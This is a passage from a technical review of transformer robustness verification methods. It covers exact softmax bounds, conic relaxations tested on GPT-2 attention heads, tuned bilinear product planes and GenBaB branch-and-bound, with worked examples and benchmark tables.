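The corner property was already known for ratios of linear functions. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi contributed the short list and its use in a verifier. On rows of up to 16 scores, their solver agreed with a check of every corner to within $5\times10^{-7}$. It solved a row of 128 scores in 4.5 milliseconds.

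### Coefficients 1, 0 and −1

Return to the row of three scores, each in $[-1,1]$, and let the coefficients be 1, 0 and −1. The weighted sum is then the first attention weight minus the third. In order of increasing coefficient, the tokens are the third, the second and the first, which leaves four corners to test:

| Scores set to 1 (the others are −1) | First weight minus third |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
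| third | −0.680 |
| third and second | −0.405 |
| all | 0 |

The exact minimum is about −0.680, with weights of 0.107, 0.107 and 0.787.

A verifier that has only the separate weight intervals, $[0.063,\,0.787]$ for each weight, gets $0.063-0.787=-0.724$. Adding the condition that the weights sum to one doesn't help, because a middle weight of 0.150 would satisfy it. But no scores can produce this combination, because the first weight reaches 0.063 only if the second score is 1, and the third weight reaches 0.787 only if the second score is −1.

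The tangent planes given earlier for the log-sum-exp bounds are looser, reaching −0.869 at their worst corner. But unlike a single number, they let the verifier recover some of the dependencies between scores later.

### What "exact" covers

The minimum is exact for a single row with fixed coefficients and a given score box. In a network, the coefficients are not fixed and the scores do not fill their box. To handle this, Vertex-CROWN, the verifier that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built around the method, uses linear bound propagation to find an interval for each score. It computes a lower limit for each token's contribution to the margin and uses this limit as $c_j$, which is sound because attention weights are never negative. It then minimises each row separately and adds the results.

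Each of these steps loses accuracy. The score box omits the links among the scores and between scores and values. If the three scores in the example always moved by the same amount, the true minimum would be 0, not −0.680. Different rows may also have their worst cases at different inputs. If a feed-forward network follows the attention, the verifier must first replace that network with linear bounds, which adds error.

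On tiny test problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi estimated these losses using a dense grid of inputs. For a single attention row, exact minimisation improved the bound by 0.048 compared with the convex softmax bounds, but left it 0.205 below the true minimum. Loose limits on the values caused 0.157 of this gap. In a network with a ReLU layer after the attention, relaxing that layer alone loosened the bound by 0.625. These problems are too small to represent real networks, but they show that handling softmax exactly can still leave most of the slack.

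### Synthetic rows and small attention blocks

The largest comparison used random attention problems with 4 to 128 scores per row, 600 for each length, and an input radius of 0.02. Vertex-Softmax proved 18.0% of the properties with 4 scores, compared with 12.8% for the convex bounds of Wei and colleagues and 16.5% for a GaLileo-style bound. With 16 scores it proved 0.7%, and from 32 scores on neither Vertex-Softmax nor the convex bounds proved anything. (The GaLileo-style bound is the reimplementation mentioned earlier, and its tests stopped at 16 scores.)

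Vertex-Softmax was guaranteed to come out ahead, since no sound method restricted to the score box can give a higher bound. In the experiment with 128 scores, the average distance between the bound and the best attack was 0.543, down from 0.677 for the convex bounds, and the computation was 24 times faster. The average margin under attack was only 0.011 at that length, so many of the properties being verified may have been false. The score boxes were also wide because they came from plain interval arithmetic.

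Comparisons with stronger verifiers used much smaller samples. The table gives the percentage of cases certified. Branch-and-bound had 600 seconds per case, and timeouts and memory errors count as failures:

| Block and radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Branch-and-bound | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, width 16, 0.05 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| 4 tokens, width 32, 0.03 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 50.0 |
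| Multi-head with residual connection, 0.03 | 31.3 | 41.0 | not run | 33.7 |
| Multi-head with residual connection, 0.05 | 0.0 | 6.7 | not run | 16.3 |

The first two rows cover synthetic blocks with 24 cases each, so the lead over branch-and-bound is three cases in one and five in the other. The last two rows cover an image classifier. Vertex-CROWN took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, less than even CROWN. At a radius of 0.03 in the residual block, α-CROWN did better because its tuned slopes tighten the whole network, not just the softmax.

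### MNIST patches

The gains were clearest on small MNIST classifiers that split the digit into patches, apply one attention layer and end with a linear classifier. Perturbations lie in an $\ell_\infty$ ball on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of 0.03 lets each pixel change by nearly eight brightness levels out of 255. The two-class networks distinguish zeros from ones.

| Task | Tokens | Radius | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
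|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Two classes | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two classes | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two classes | 49 | 0.02 | 84.0% | 97.2% |
| Two classes | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten classes | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten classes | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These are shares of the correctly classified images. The two-class networks are more than 99% accurate, so their shares of all images are almost the same. The ten-class network is 87.5% accurate, so 12.9% corresponds to roughly 11% of all images. The results are averages over two or three training runs, and the gain varied a lot between runs. For 16 tokens at 0.03, resampling the three runs gave gains from 39 to 67 percentage points.

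CROWN's average margin bound in the 16-token, two-class network fell from 1.9 at a radius of 0.02 to −74.5 at 0.05, while Vertex-CROWN's fell from 4.6 to −2.1. Over a wide box, the plane CROWN uses as a lower bound can drop far below any value softmax could produce. The exact minimum used by Vertex-CROWN is a weighted average of the coefficients, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them.

### Full blocks with a feed-forward network

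For complete blocks, with attention, a residual connection and a feed-forward network of width 64, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used a hybrid. It computes both the CROWN bound and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each rival class and keeps the higher one. The percentages here are of all test images, with misclassified ones counted as failures. They come from 100 images in each of five training runs, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and greyscale CIFAR-10:

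| Dataset | Width, heads | Clean accuracy | Radius | CROWN | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32, 4 | 70.8% | 0.03 | 0.0% | 5.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16, 2 | 67.2% | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 32, 4 | 34.6% | 0.005 | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 32, 4 | 34.6% | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

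The gains are smaller than on the MNIST patches, and at small radii the exact minimum often does not improve the bound. On the wider Fashion-MNIST network, the hybrid improved the bound for only 31% of the correctly classified images at radius 0.01, but for 99.7% at 0.02.

The hybrid is also slower, taking 1.13 seconds per image on a similar MNIST block compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting and testing corners took about 0.0002 seconds of that, and nearly all the rest was spent computing bounds on scores, values and later layers. Floating-point rounding probably didn't affect the counts, at least for the wider Fashion-MNIST network at 0.02, where no certified margin was below $10^{-4}$.

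All of these networks have one block, and none is a deep transformer with layer normalisation. The CIFAR-10 classifier is also so inaccurate that its certified rates show little beyond the direction of the improvement.

### When a token's score and value move together

Ataei uses a two-token construction to show how much a score box can lose. Here is a version with simple numbers. An input $u$ varies between −0.5 and 0.5. The first token has score $u/2$ and value $2u$, and the second always has score 0 and value 1. The output is smallest at $u=-0.5$, where the first token's value is −1 and its weight is 0.438:

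$$0.438\times(-1)+0.562\times1=0.124 .$$

A verifier with the score box uses only the bounds that the score lies in $[-0.25,\,0.25]$ and the value is at least −1. It combines the lowest value with the highest score and gets a lower bound of −0.124. The true minimum is positive, but this bound is negative, so the proof fails even though the softmax step is exact.

No sound method that uses only the ranges can fix this. If the score and the value depended on two independent inputs, their ranges would be unchanged but the output could reach −0.124, so any sound bound computed from the ranges alone must allow for that value.

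Shrinking the perturbation doesn't remove the problem either, because the loss and the output's range both shrink in proportion to the radius. In this example the loss is about 28% of the range, and this share falls only towards 14% as the radius shrinks. Ataei calls such a bound first-order. The loss of a second-order bound shrinks with the square of the radius, so it becomes negligible compared with the range.

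If the query is fixed, keeping the link between score and value is cheap. The condition behind the short list of corners still works when the value $v_j$ of each token can vary. To find out whether the output can fall below $\mu$, ask whether

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(v_j-\mu)$$

can be negative. With a fixed query, each term depends on one token only, so the verifier can minimise it over the pairs of score and value that the token can actually produce. It then adjusts $\mu$ until the smallest possible sum is zero. In the example this happens at $\mu=0.124$, where the two terms are −0.876 and 0.876. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the computation took a median of 0.13 seconds.

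The same approach handles word substitutions exactly for a single head, even if the query word also changes. The verifier solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate word at the query position. In the earlier example of a twenty-word sentence with three synonyms per word, four such problems cover every version of the sentence, one for the original query word and one for each of its synonyms.

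### A relaxation that keeps the products

When the query varies over a continuous set, Ataei uses a conic relaxation, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Its unknowns are the attention weights, the changes to the tokens, and a separate variable for each product of two of these. The attention scores and the output are linear in these unknowns.

A constraint is then needed to keep each product close to its factors. For two quantities $x$ and $y$, let $X$, $Y$ and $P$ stand for $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$. The relaxation requires the matrix of all such terms to be positive semidefinite, which implies

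$$(P-xy)^2\le (X-x^2)(Y-y^2).$$

So $P$ can differ from the true product only if both squares are overestimated. If $x$ and $y$ are perturbations of size at most $r$, the relaxation limits $X$ and $Y$ to $r^2$, and the error in $P$ can't exceed $r^2$. This covers the query–key products.

In the weighted sum, each weight multiplies a perturbation. The weight may not be small, but its interval is narrow when the perturbation is small. The relaxation uses the constraint $(a-\underline a)(\overline a-a)\ge0$ for a weight $a$ in $[\underline a,\overline a]$, which limits the overestimate of $a^2$ to at most a quarter of the squared interval width. The error in the product of weight and perturbation is then at most $r(\overline a-\underline a)/2$, which is again second-order. When Ataei replaced this constraint with the weaker $a^2\le a$ on synthetic heads, the gap became nearly first-order.

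For softmax, the relaxation writes each weight as $a_j=e^{t_j}$, where $t_j$ is the score minus the logarithm of the row's sum of exponentials. It imposes $a_j\ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, bounds $a_j$ above by a chord, and requires the weights to sum to one. The chord lets a weight be slightly too large, but this affects the bound only if that token's value is more extreme than the average. Heads with the same total chord error can therefore have very different gaps.

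The relaxation therefore keeps the links between query and key, between a token's score and its value, and among the weights of a row. It remains approximate because it uses chords and doesn't force each product unknown to equal the product of its factors. A general-purpose solver can also introduce error. In a preliminary run on 60,154 synthetic problems, 230 of the solver's answers were invalid, by up to 0.00066. Ataei corrects for this by computing a bound that is valid even if the solver stops early, though the allowance for rounding is not fully rigorous.

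### Accuracy and cost on GPT-2

The main tests cover all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each layer-normalised token vector that a head reads can move within a Euclidean ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of the vector's norm. The tests bound the head's output in one direction, so they measure how far that output can move, not whether GPT-2's prediction changes.

Accuracy is given as the gap between the bound and the worst case, divided by the range over which the output actually moves. The worst case is exact when the query is fixed and otherwise comes from the best attack. These are median gaps with five tokens in the context. The greedy bound is a fast method, also by Ataei, that uses only weight intervals and value ranges, plus a limit on how far the weights can move in total:

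| Query | Relative radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Greedy bound | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.002 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 0.01 | 11.3% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Varying | 0.001 | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.5% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.002 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 0.005 | 63.6% | 52.7% | 23.3% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.01 | 217% | 172% | 26.9% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter than both versions of linear bound propagation in all 5,760 comparisons. The greedy bound never got much below 20%, as expected of a first-order method. With a varying query, CROWN was better than the greedy bound at small radii and much worse at large ones. The pattern was similar on Fashion-MNIST, where Vertex-CROWN rarely improved on CROWN at a radius of 0.01 but nearly always did at 0.02. Methods based on ranges seem most useful when the scores can vary a lot.

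The relative radii are small because, at a radius of 1% and with up to 13 tokens, the bounds for a typical head already allow some attention weight to vary by a factor of about 14. Splitting score intervals helps in this range. On one five-token prompt, 24 solves per head cut the median gap at 1% from 8.7% to 2.0%.

Computation time is the limiting factor. With a varying query, one conic bound took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 seconds for 9 and 382 seconds for 13, on four processor threads. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for 5 tokens. At 382 seconds per head, bounding all 144 heads in sequence for one prompt, position and radius would take about 15 hours. Ataei describes a smaller relaxation whose size grows linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

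The method also does not yet extend from one head to a whole network, where the potential gain is larger. When a token of 768 coordinates moves within a Euclidean ball, a verifier that bounds each squared coordinate separately overestimates the second-order part of the variance inside layer normalisation by a factor of 767, because the coordinates can't all reach their extremes at once. For whole GPT-2 blocks, Ataei predicts that a verifier handling one operation at a time overestimates the second-order part by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted. The activation function in the feed-forward network and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of the predicted total.

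## Tighter bounds on the products inside attention

A verifier that minimises softmax exactly must still bound the products on either side of it. The 2020 verifier bounds each product with a fixed pair of planes, chosen to keep the average gap small, while later verifiers adjust the planes to suit the property being verified.

### Why the best plane on average can fail

For $x$ in $[1,2]$ and $y$ in $[3,5]$, as before, the 2020 lower plane for $xy$ is $3x+y-3$. The other lower plane with the same average gap is $5x+2y-10$, which comes from $(2-x)(5-y)\ge0$. We call it the opposite plane because it is least accurate at $(1,3)$, where the 2020 plane is exact, and exact at $(2,5)$, where the 2020 plane is least accurate.

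Now suppose the rest of the network turns the product into the margin

$$h=xy-4x-1.5y+7 .$$

Its true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Replacing $xy$ with the 2020 plane gives the bound $-x-0.5y+4$, which falls to −0.5 at $(2,5)$. The opposite plane gives $x+0.5y-3$, which falls to −0.5 at $(1,3)$, so neither plane alone proves the property. Their average, $4x+1.5y-6.5$, cancels the linear terms and gives a bound of 0.5 everywhere.

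The best plane depends on how later layers use the product and on where else $x$ and $y$ enter the margin, so always using the average does not solve the problem. For the margin $xy-3x-y+4$, the 2020 plane gives the true minimum of 1, the average plane gives 0 and the opposite plane gives −1.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that success depends on the gap at the input where the true margin is smallest, not on the average gap. Finding that input in advance is intractable, so they look for bounds that a verifier can adjust during a proof.

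### Interpolating between two planes

In the appendix to their paper on GenBaB, Shi and colleagues mix the two lower planes with a parameter $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$:

$$xy\;\ge\;\bigl(\alpha l_y+(1-\alpha)u_y\bigr)x+\bigl(\alpha l_x+(1-\alpha)u_x\bigr)y-\alpha\, l_xl_y-(1-\alpha)\,u_xu_y .$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the 2020 plane and $\alpha=0$ the opposite one. The proof of soundness takes one line. If $P$ and $P'$ are both at most $xy$, then

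$$\alpha P+(1-\alpha)P'\;\le\;\alpha\,xy+(1-\alpha)\,xy\;=\;xy .$$

The upper bound works the same way with a parameter of its own. In the example, it mixes $5x+y-5$ with $3x+2y-6$.

The gap below the product shows what $\alpha$ controls:

$$\alpha\,(x-l_x)(y-l_y)+(1-\alpha)\,(u_x-x)(u_y-y).$$

At $(1,5)$ and $(2,3)$ both terms are zero, so every plane in the family is exact there. At the other two corners, the errors always add up to 2, the product of the interval widths. Changing $\alpha$ moves error from one of these corners to the other.

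The verifier uses the gradient of the bound to decide which way to move $\alpha$. For the margin $h$ above, the lower bound is $-0.5+2\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below one half and $1.5-2\alpha$ when it is above. At the 2020 plane, where $\alpha=1$, the gradient is −2, so the verifier lowers $\alpha$. The bound becomes positive once $\alpha$ drops below 0.75, and the verifier can stop there without finding the optimum.

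If every product has its own pair of parameters, the attention scores of just one head already involve 131,072 parameters for a 32-word input and query vectors of length 64. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients in training, gives the derivative of the final bound with respect to all the parameters in one backward pass.

The four planes are older than transformer verification. Optimisation researchers call them McCormick envelopes, and *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) uses all four as constraints in a convex relaxation of quadratic properties. Shi and colleagues extended α-CROWN to tune the choice among them, which it could not previously do for products. Their experiments combine these planes with tuned bounds for other operations and with branch-and-bound, so they don't isolate the planes' contribution.

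### Tangents to a curved bound

Huang and colleagues tested this interpolation and a second family of planes, which they derive from a curved bound. Let $m_x$ and $r_x$ be the midpoint and half-width of the interval for $x$, and write $X=(x-m_x)/r_x$, which runs from −1 to 1. Define $Y$ in the same way. Then

$$xy=m_y x+m_x y-m_xm_y+r_xr_y\,XY .$$

Only the last term is nonlinear, and since $X^2$ and $Y^2$ are at most 1,

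$$XY=\tfrac12(X+Y)^2-\tfrac12X^2-\tfrac12Y^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12(X+Y)^2-1 .$$

The right-hand side is a convex quadratic that is exact at all four corners of the rectangle. Its average gap is two thirds that of the best planes, and Huang and colleagues prove that no other convex quadratic lower bound has a smaller average gap.

The verifier has to replace the quadratic with a tangent plane before propagating it, as with the curved softmax bounds. The tangent plane at any point gives a sound bound, and the verifier tunes that point's two coordinates.

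This loses the advantage of the curve. In the example, the tangent at $(1.75,\,4.5)$ is $5x+2y-10.25$, which is just the opposite plane lowered by 0.25. The same happens in general. Write $T=X+Y$ and let $t$ be its value at the point of contact. Apart from the common linear part and the factor $r_xr_y$, the tangent planes are

$$t\,T-\tfrac12t^2-1,\qquad -2\le t\le2,$$

and the interpolated planes are

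$$a\,T-1,\qquad -1\le a\le1 .$$

If $t$ lies between −1 and 1, choosing $a=t$ gives a parallel plane that is higher by $t^2/2$. If $t>1$, the plane with $a=1$ is at least as high as the tangent everywhere on the rectangle, and if $t<-1$, the plane with $a=-1$ is. So for every tangent plane, some interpolated plane is at least as good over the whole rectangle.

Huang and colleagues tune the parameters by gradient descent with a step size of 0.2, passing each one through a sigmoid function to keep it in its allowed range. The tangent version starts from the centre of the rectangle, where its plane is the average of the two known ones. The interpolated version starts with about 98% of the weight on the 2020 plane.

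### Certified radii, January 2026

The experiments follow the 2020 design, with one perturbed word and networks of the same depths and hidden sizes. Huang and colleagues took 20 correctly classified sentences from each dataset, which gave 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. These are the average certified radii in the $\ell_2$ norm. The last column counts the cases where interpolation gave a larger radius than both other methods:

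| Dataset, layers | 2020 planes | Tangents | Interpolation | Gain over 2020 planes | Interpolation best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% | 31 of 60 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% | 56 of 60 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% | 58 of 60 |
| SST, 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% | 17 of 50 |
| SST, 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% | 45 of 50 |
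| SST, 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% | 44 of 50 |

The radii for the 2020 planes differ from those in the 2020 paper because the networks and sentences are different. Interpolation increased the average radius by 0.3% to 10% across all three norms. The gains are small but consistent, at least with two or three layers.

With one layer and one perturbed word, most products of queries and keys have a fixed factor, so there is less to tune. The one-layer SST result fits this explanation, but the largest gain was on one-layer Yelp in the $\ell_1$ norm, from 1.156 to 1.275.

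Tangents did worse than interpolation on average in every setting, and worse than the fixed planes on one-layer SST. They still gave the largest radius in 76 cases across the three norms. The interpolated family contains planes at least as good, so tangents probably did better in those cases because tuning all the planes together is a non-convex problem and the two versions start from different points. For the same reason, interpolation sometimes did worse than the 2020 planes, even though they are a limiting case of it.

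In the introduction, Huang and colleagues say that their approach can verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. The experiments support a different claim, which they also make: their verifiers beat the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The win counts add up to 849 of 990. (At least one count is wrong, since interpolation has 54 wins on the 50 SST cases for two layers in $\ell_1$.)

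On the three-layer Yelp network, interpolation increased the certified radius in at least 58 of 60 cases in each norm. In each of these cases, the tuned planes give a proof at some radii where the fixed planes do not. On average, these radii run from 0.130 to 0.142 in $\ell_2$. Huang and colleagues did not count proofs at a common fixed radius, so their results cannot be compared with the other methods by percentage of instances certified.

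They also tuned the planes to narrow the intervals inside the network, using an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3. The tuned planes' advantage over the 2020 planes grew with depth across the six sets of dot products in a three-layer network, because narrower intervals in one layer allow closer planes in the next.

One attempted proof at a fixed radius took up to 100 seconds on a three-layer network, compared with up to 21 seconds with the fixed planes. Finding a certified radius takes about 15 attempts, so the worst case is roughly 25 minutes instead of 5.

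### Rewriting the choice of plane as a ReLU

A verifier could keep both lower planes instead of mixing them, and use whichever is higher at each point. This bounds the product more tightly, but the bound has a crease where the planes cross. Carrying every combination of planes through the network would take exponentially many bounds.

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced BuFFeT, which expresses the crease as a ReLU. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the lower planes and $Q$ and $Q'$ the upper ones. Then

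$$\max(P,P')=P+\mathrm{ReLU}(P'-P),\qquad \min(Q,Q')=Q-\mathrm{ReLU}(Q-Q').$$

BuFFeT introduces these ReLUs only in the proof, to bound the multiplications in attention's dot products. For the exponential and the reciprocal inside softmax, it keeps the linear bounds from 2020.

Verifiers have well-tested ways to bound a ReLU by straight lines. Here only the lower line $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)\ge\alpha t$ is necessary, with $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$, because a smaller ReLU makes the lower bound lower and the upper bound higher, which is safe in both cases. Substituting it gives

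$$P+\alpha(P'-P)=(1-\alpha)P+\alpha P' .$$

This is the interpolated plane from GenBaB's appendix with $\alpha$ replaced by $1-\alpha$. The ReLU therefore adds no new planes, but it makes it possible to choose among the existing ones using methods developed for ordinary ReLU networks.

Replacing the two planes with a single plane doesn't have to lose accuracy either. If the ranges of the factors are fixed and the rest of the margin is linear, then by the minimax theorem the best $\alpha$ gives the same lower bound on the margin as keeping both planes. In the example with the margin $h$, both approaches give 0.5.

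Liu and colleagues adapted two methods for choosing $\alpha$. One version, r-BuFFeT, uses a rule from DeepPoly. If the input to a ReLU lies in $[l,u]$, with $l<0<u$, the rule sets $\alpha=0$ when $|l|>u$ and $\alpha=1$ when $u>|l|$, which minimises the area between the ReLU and its bounding lines.

The printed version of this rule has a gap because it always ties if the verifier uses the same intervals for $x$ and $y$ that define the planes. The ends of the range of $P'-P$ are then plus and minus the product of the interval widths. In the example, $P'-P$ is $2x+y-7$, which ranges from −2 to 2. Since r-BuFFeT's results differ from those of the 2020 planes, the software must either compute the range in another way or settle ties in favour of the opposite plane.

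The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, tunes every $\alpha$ with Adam, a standard neural-network optimiser, to minimise $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lower bound on the margin. It stops as soon as $m$ is positive.

### BuFFeT's radii and cost

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, five on SST and five on Yelp. Eight were transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers. These had eight heads and a hidden size of 512, and omitted the division in layer normalisation. The other two were versions of TinyBERT with four layers and twelve heads. They tested each model on 140 tasks, each allowing one word to vary within an $\ell_1$ ball.

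The paper plots certified radii relative to those of the 2020 verifier and does not tabulate averages. With one layer, all three methods gave similar radii on SST, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on Yelp. With six layers, the rule increased the radius by a factor of up to 1.8 and o-BuFFeT by up to 3.6. On TinyBERT the largest factor was about 2.7. Typical gains were smaller than these maximums. The rule sometimes gave a smaller radius than the 2020 verifier on six-layer Yelp and on TinyBERT, while o-BuFFeT did so in only one task.

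The average times in seconds were:

| Model | SST: 2020 | SST: rule | SST: optimised | Yelp: 2020 | Yelp: rule | Yelp: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

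The rule adds only 10% to 70% to the time, while optimisation takes 34 to 97 times as long as the 2020 verifier. On the six-layer SST model, optimisation takes about 16 minutes. That ratio doesn't grow with depth, because each gradient step takes about as long as one run of the 2020 verifier and the number of steps stays roughly the same.

In one of three runs on Yelp at a fixed radius, o-BuFFeT started from random values of $\alpha$, proved the property after about 100 steps and needed about 600 to overtake the margin bound from the 2020 planes. In another, the 2020 planes gave a negative bound and could not prove the property, while o-BuFFeT's bound became positive after about 800 steps.

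Much of this extra running time may be avoidable. Huang and colleagues tune the same family of planes but start close to the 2020 planes, and their slowest queries took about five times as long as the baseline's. The two ratios come from different networks and stopping rules, so the comparison is only rough. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the 2020 values in future work.

Better product planes also combine well with better softmax bounds. On the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius, the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues raised the margin bound by an average of 1.18%, o-BuFFeT with 100 steps raised it by 0.46%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the two methods remove different errors. These percentages are a poor guide to the possible gain in radius, because at a small radius most of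 the margin bound is the margin at the unperturbed input.

Neither group compared its radii with those of DeepT or DROWN. On a three-layer SST network, interpolated product planes increased the 2020 verifier's radius by 3% but took up to about five times as long. DROWN's tighter ReLU bounds increased the radius far more on another three-layer SST network and added less time, though they used more memory. For shallow text classifiers, tightening the bounds on the network's own ReLUs therefore seems a better use of extra computation than tightening those on the products inside attention. It is unclear whether this also holds at six layers.

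### Errors that no choice of planes removes

For every $\alpha$, the gap at the centre of the rectangle is a quarter of the product of the interval widths, so tuning $\alpha$ can't reduce it. With several products, these gaps can add up to an error that no input produces.

Suppose two queries and two keys are single numbers, each in $[-1,1]$, and the margin contains

$$q_1k_1+q_1k_2+q_2k_1-q_2k_2 .$$

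Grouping the terms as $q_1(k_1+k_2)+q_2(k_1-k_2)$ shows that the true minimum is −2. But when all four numbers are zero, every interpolated lower plane equals −1 and every upper plane equals 1. The lower bounds on the four terms then add up to −4 for any choice of $\alpha$, so the overall lower bound can't be higher than −4.

The relaxation treats each product separately, but the true minimum must use the same queries and keys in all four. Boland (2015), in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, studied how large the resulting gap can become for sums of products in general. The limit Ataei proves for bounding one operation at a time has the same cause, which is why tuned slopes narrowed the gap on GPT-2 far less than the conic relaxation did.

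Narrower intervals reduce the gap at the centre. If the verifier splits each query's range at zero, it gets four smaller problems, and in each the best interpolated planes give a lower bound of exactly −2.

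## Branch-and-bound on CIFAR-10 vision transformers: GenBaB

In the example with two queries and two keys, splitting both queries at zero closed the gap but turned one problem into four. A head with 32 tokens and query vectors of length 64 has 2,048 query coordinates, and splitting each once would give $2^{2048}$ subproblems. A verifier therefore has to choose its splits carefully.

GenBaB is a set of rules for making this choice in networks with any kind of nonlinear operation. Shi and colleagues published it at the TACAS conference in 2025. It is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN with branch-and-bound and won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. Most earlier branch-and-bound verifiers could split only ReLUs, and a few could also split S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid.

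GenBaB splits the range of an input to a nonlinear operation, not the operation itself. In attention, many operations often share an input, so one split can tighten the bounds on all of them. A query coordinate multiplies the matching coordinate of every key, which makes 32 products with 32 tokens. An attention weight multiplies every coordinate of its token's value vector, which makes 64 products if the vector has length 64. GenBaB can also split the scores that enter the exponentials, the quantities that enter the division in softmax, and the inputs of the ReLUs.

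### One round of the search

Take the four products from the earlier example and suppose that the margin is

$$h=q_1k_1+q_1k_2+q_2k_1-q_2k_2+2.5 ,$$

with all four numbers in $[-1,1]$. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds. Bounding each product separately gives $-4+2.5=-1.5$.

GenBaB always starts with linear bound propagation on the whole problem and stops if that succeeds. Here it fails, so the verifier sets up a pool of subproblems. Each subproblem is a list of ranges for the quantities inside the network, and at first the pool holds only the original list. A round then goes as follows:

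1. Take a subproblem from the pool.
2. Choose a quantity to split, say $q_1$.
3. Look up a branching point for its range, here 0.
4. Make two copies of the subproblem, one with $q_1$ in $[-1,0]$ and one with $q_1$ in $[0,1]$.
5. Compute a new lower bound on the margin for each copy. With the best planes, both are −0.5.
6. Discard any copy with a positive bound and return the others to the pool.

Both copies go back into the pool. In the next two rounds the verifier splits $q_2$ in each copy. All four resulting parts have a bound of 0.5, so the pool is now empty and the property is true. The proof took seven bound computations for four products. A real run processes many subproblems in parallel on a graphics card and keeps the rest of the pool in ordinary memory.

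Narrowing a range allows closer lines and planes, but the verifier still minimises its final linear function over the whole input set, including inputs that belong to the other half of the split. Suppose the bound for the half with $x\le0$ is $h\ge0.5-x$, where $x$ depends on the input and can reach 1. The minimum is then −0.5, at $x=1$, which this half excludes.

GenBaB corrects for this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\beta\ge0$ that it tunes by gradient steps. In this half $x$ is never positive, so adding $\beta x$ can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays sound:

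$$h\;\ge\;0.5-x+\beta x .$$

With $\beta=1$ the bound is 0.5 for every input. Shi, Jin and colleagues, in *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an early version of the GenBaB paper, measured how much the multipliers help. On a four-layer network with sine activations, the number of proofs rose from 49 to 64 out of 100. On a similar sigmoid network it rose from 47 to 53. (That version is undated, but Shi, Jin and colleagues (2023) showed a poster with the same title at a workshop.)

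To save time, GenBaB does not recompute the ranges of the quantities it hasn't split. This matters in attention, where several nonlinear operations follow one another. In the row of three scores from −1 to 1, the sum of exponentials lies in $[1.104,\,8.155]$. Restricting the first score to $[0,1]$ raises the true minimum of the sum to 1.736 and moves the line above the exponential closer to the curve, but the verifier still draws the lines for the reciprocal over the old range.

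### Where to split

A ReLU has one sensible branching point, zero. Other functions leave a choice, and GenBaB chooses the point that leaves the least area between the upper and lower lines. Let $g_{[a,b]}(x)$ be the gap between the two lines that the verifier would draw over $[a,b]$. The tightness loss of splitting $[l,u]$ at $p$ is

$$P(p)=\int_l^p g_{[l,p]}(x)\,dx+\int_p^u g_{[p,u]}(x)\,dx .$$

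For a sine on $[-2,3]$, Shi and colleagues find the smallest loss at 1.52, close to the curve's peak, rather than at the midpoint, 0.50. For an operation with two inputs, the loss is a double integral. When a number is an input to several operations, its loss is the sum of their losses.

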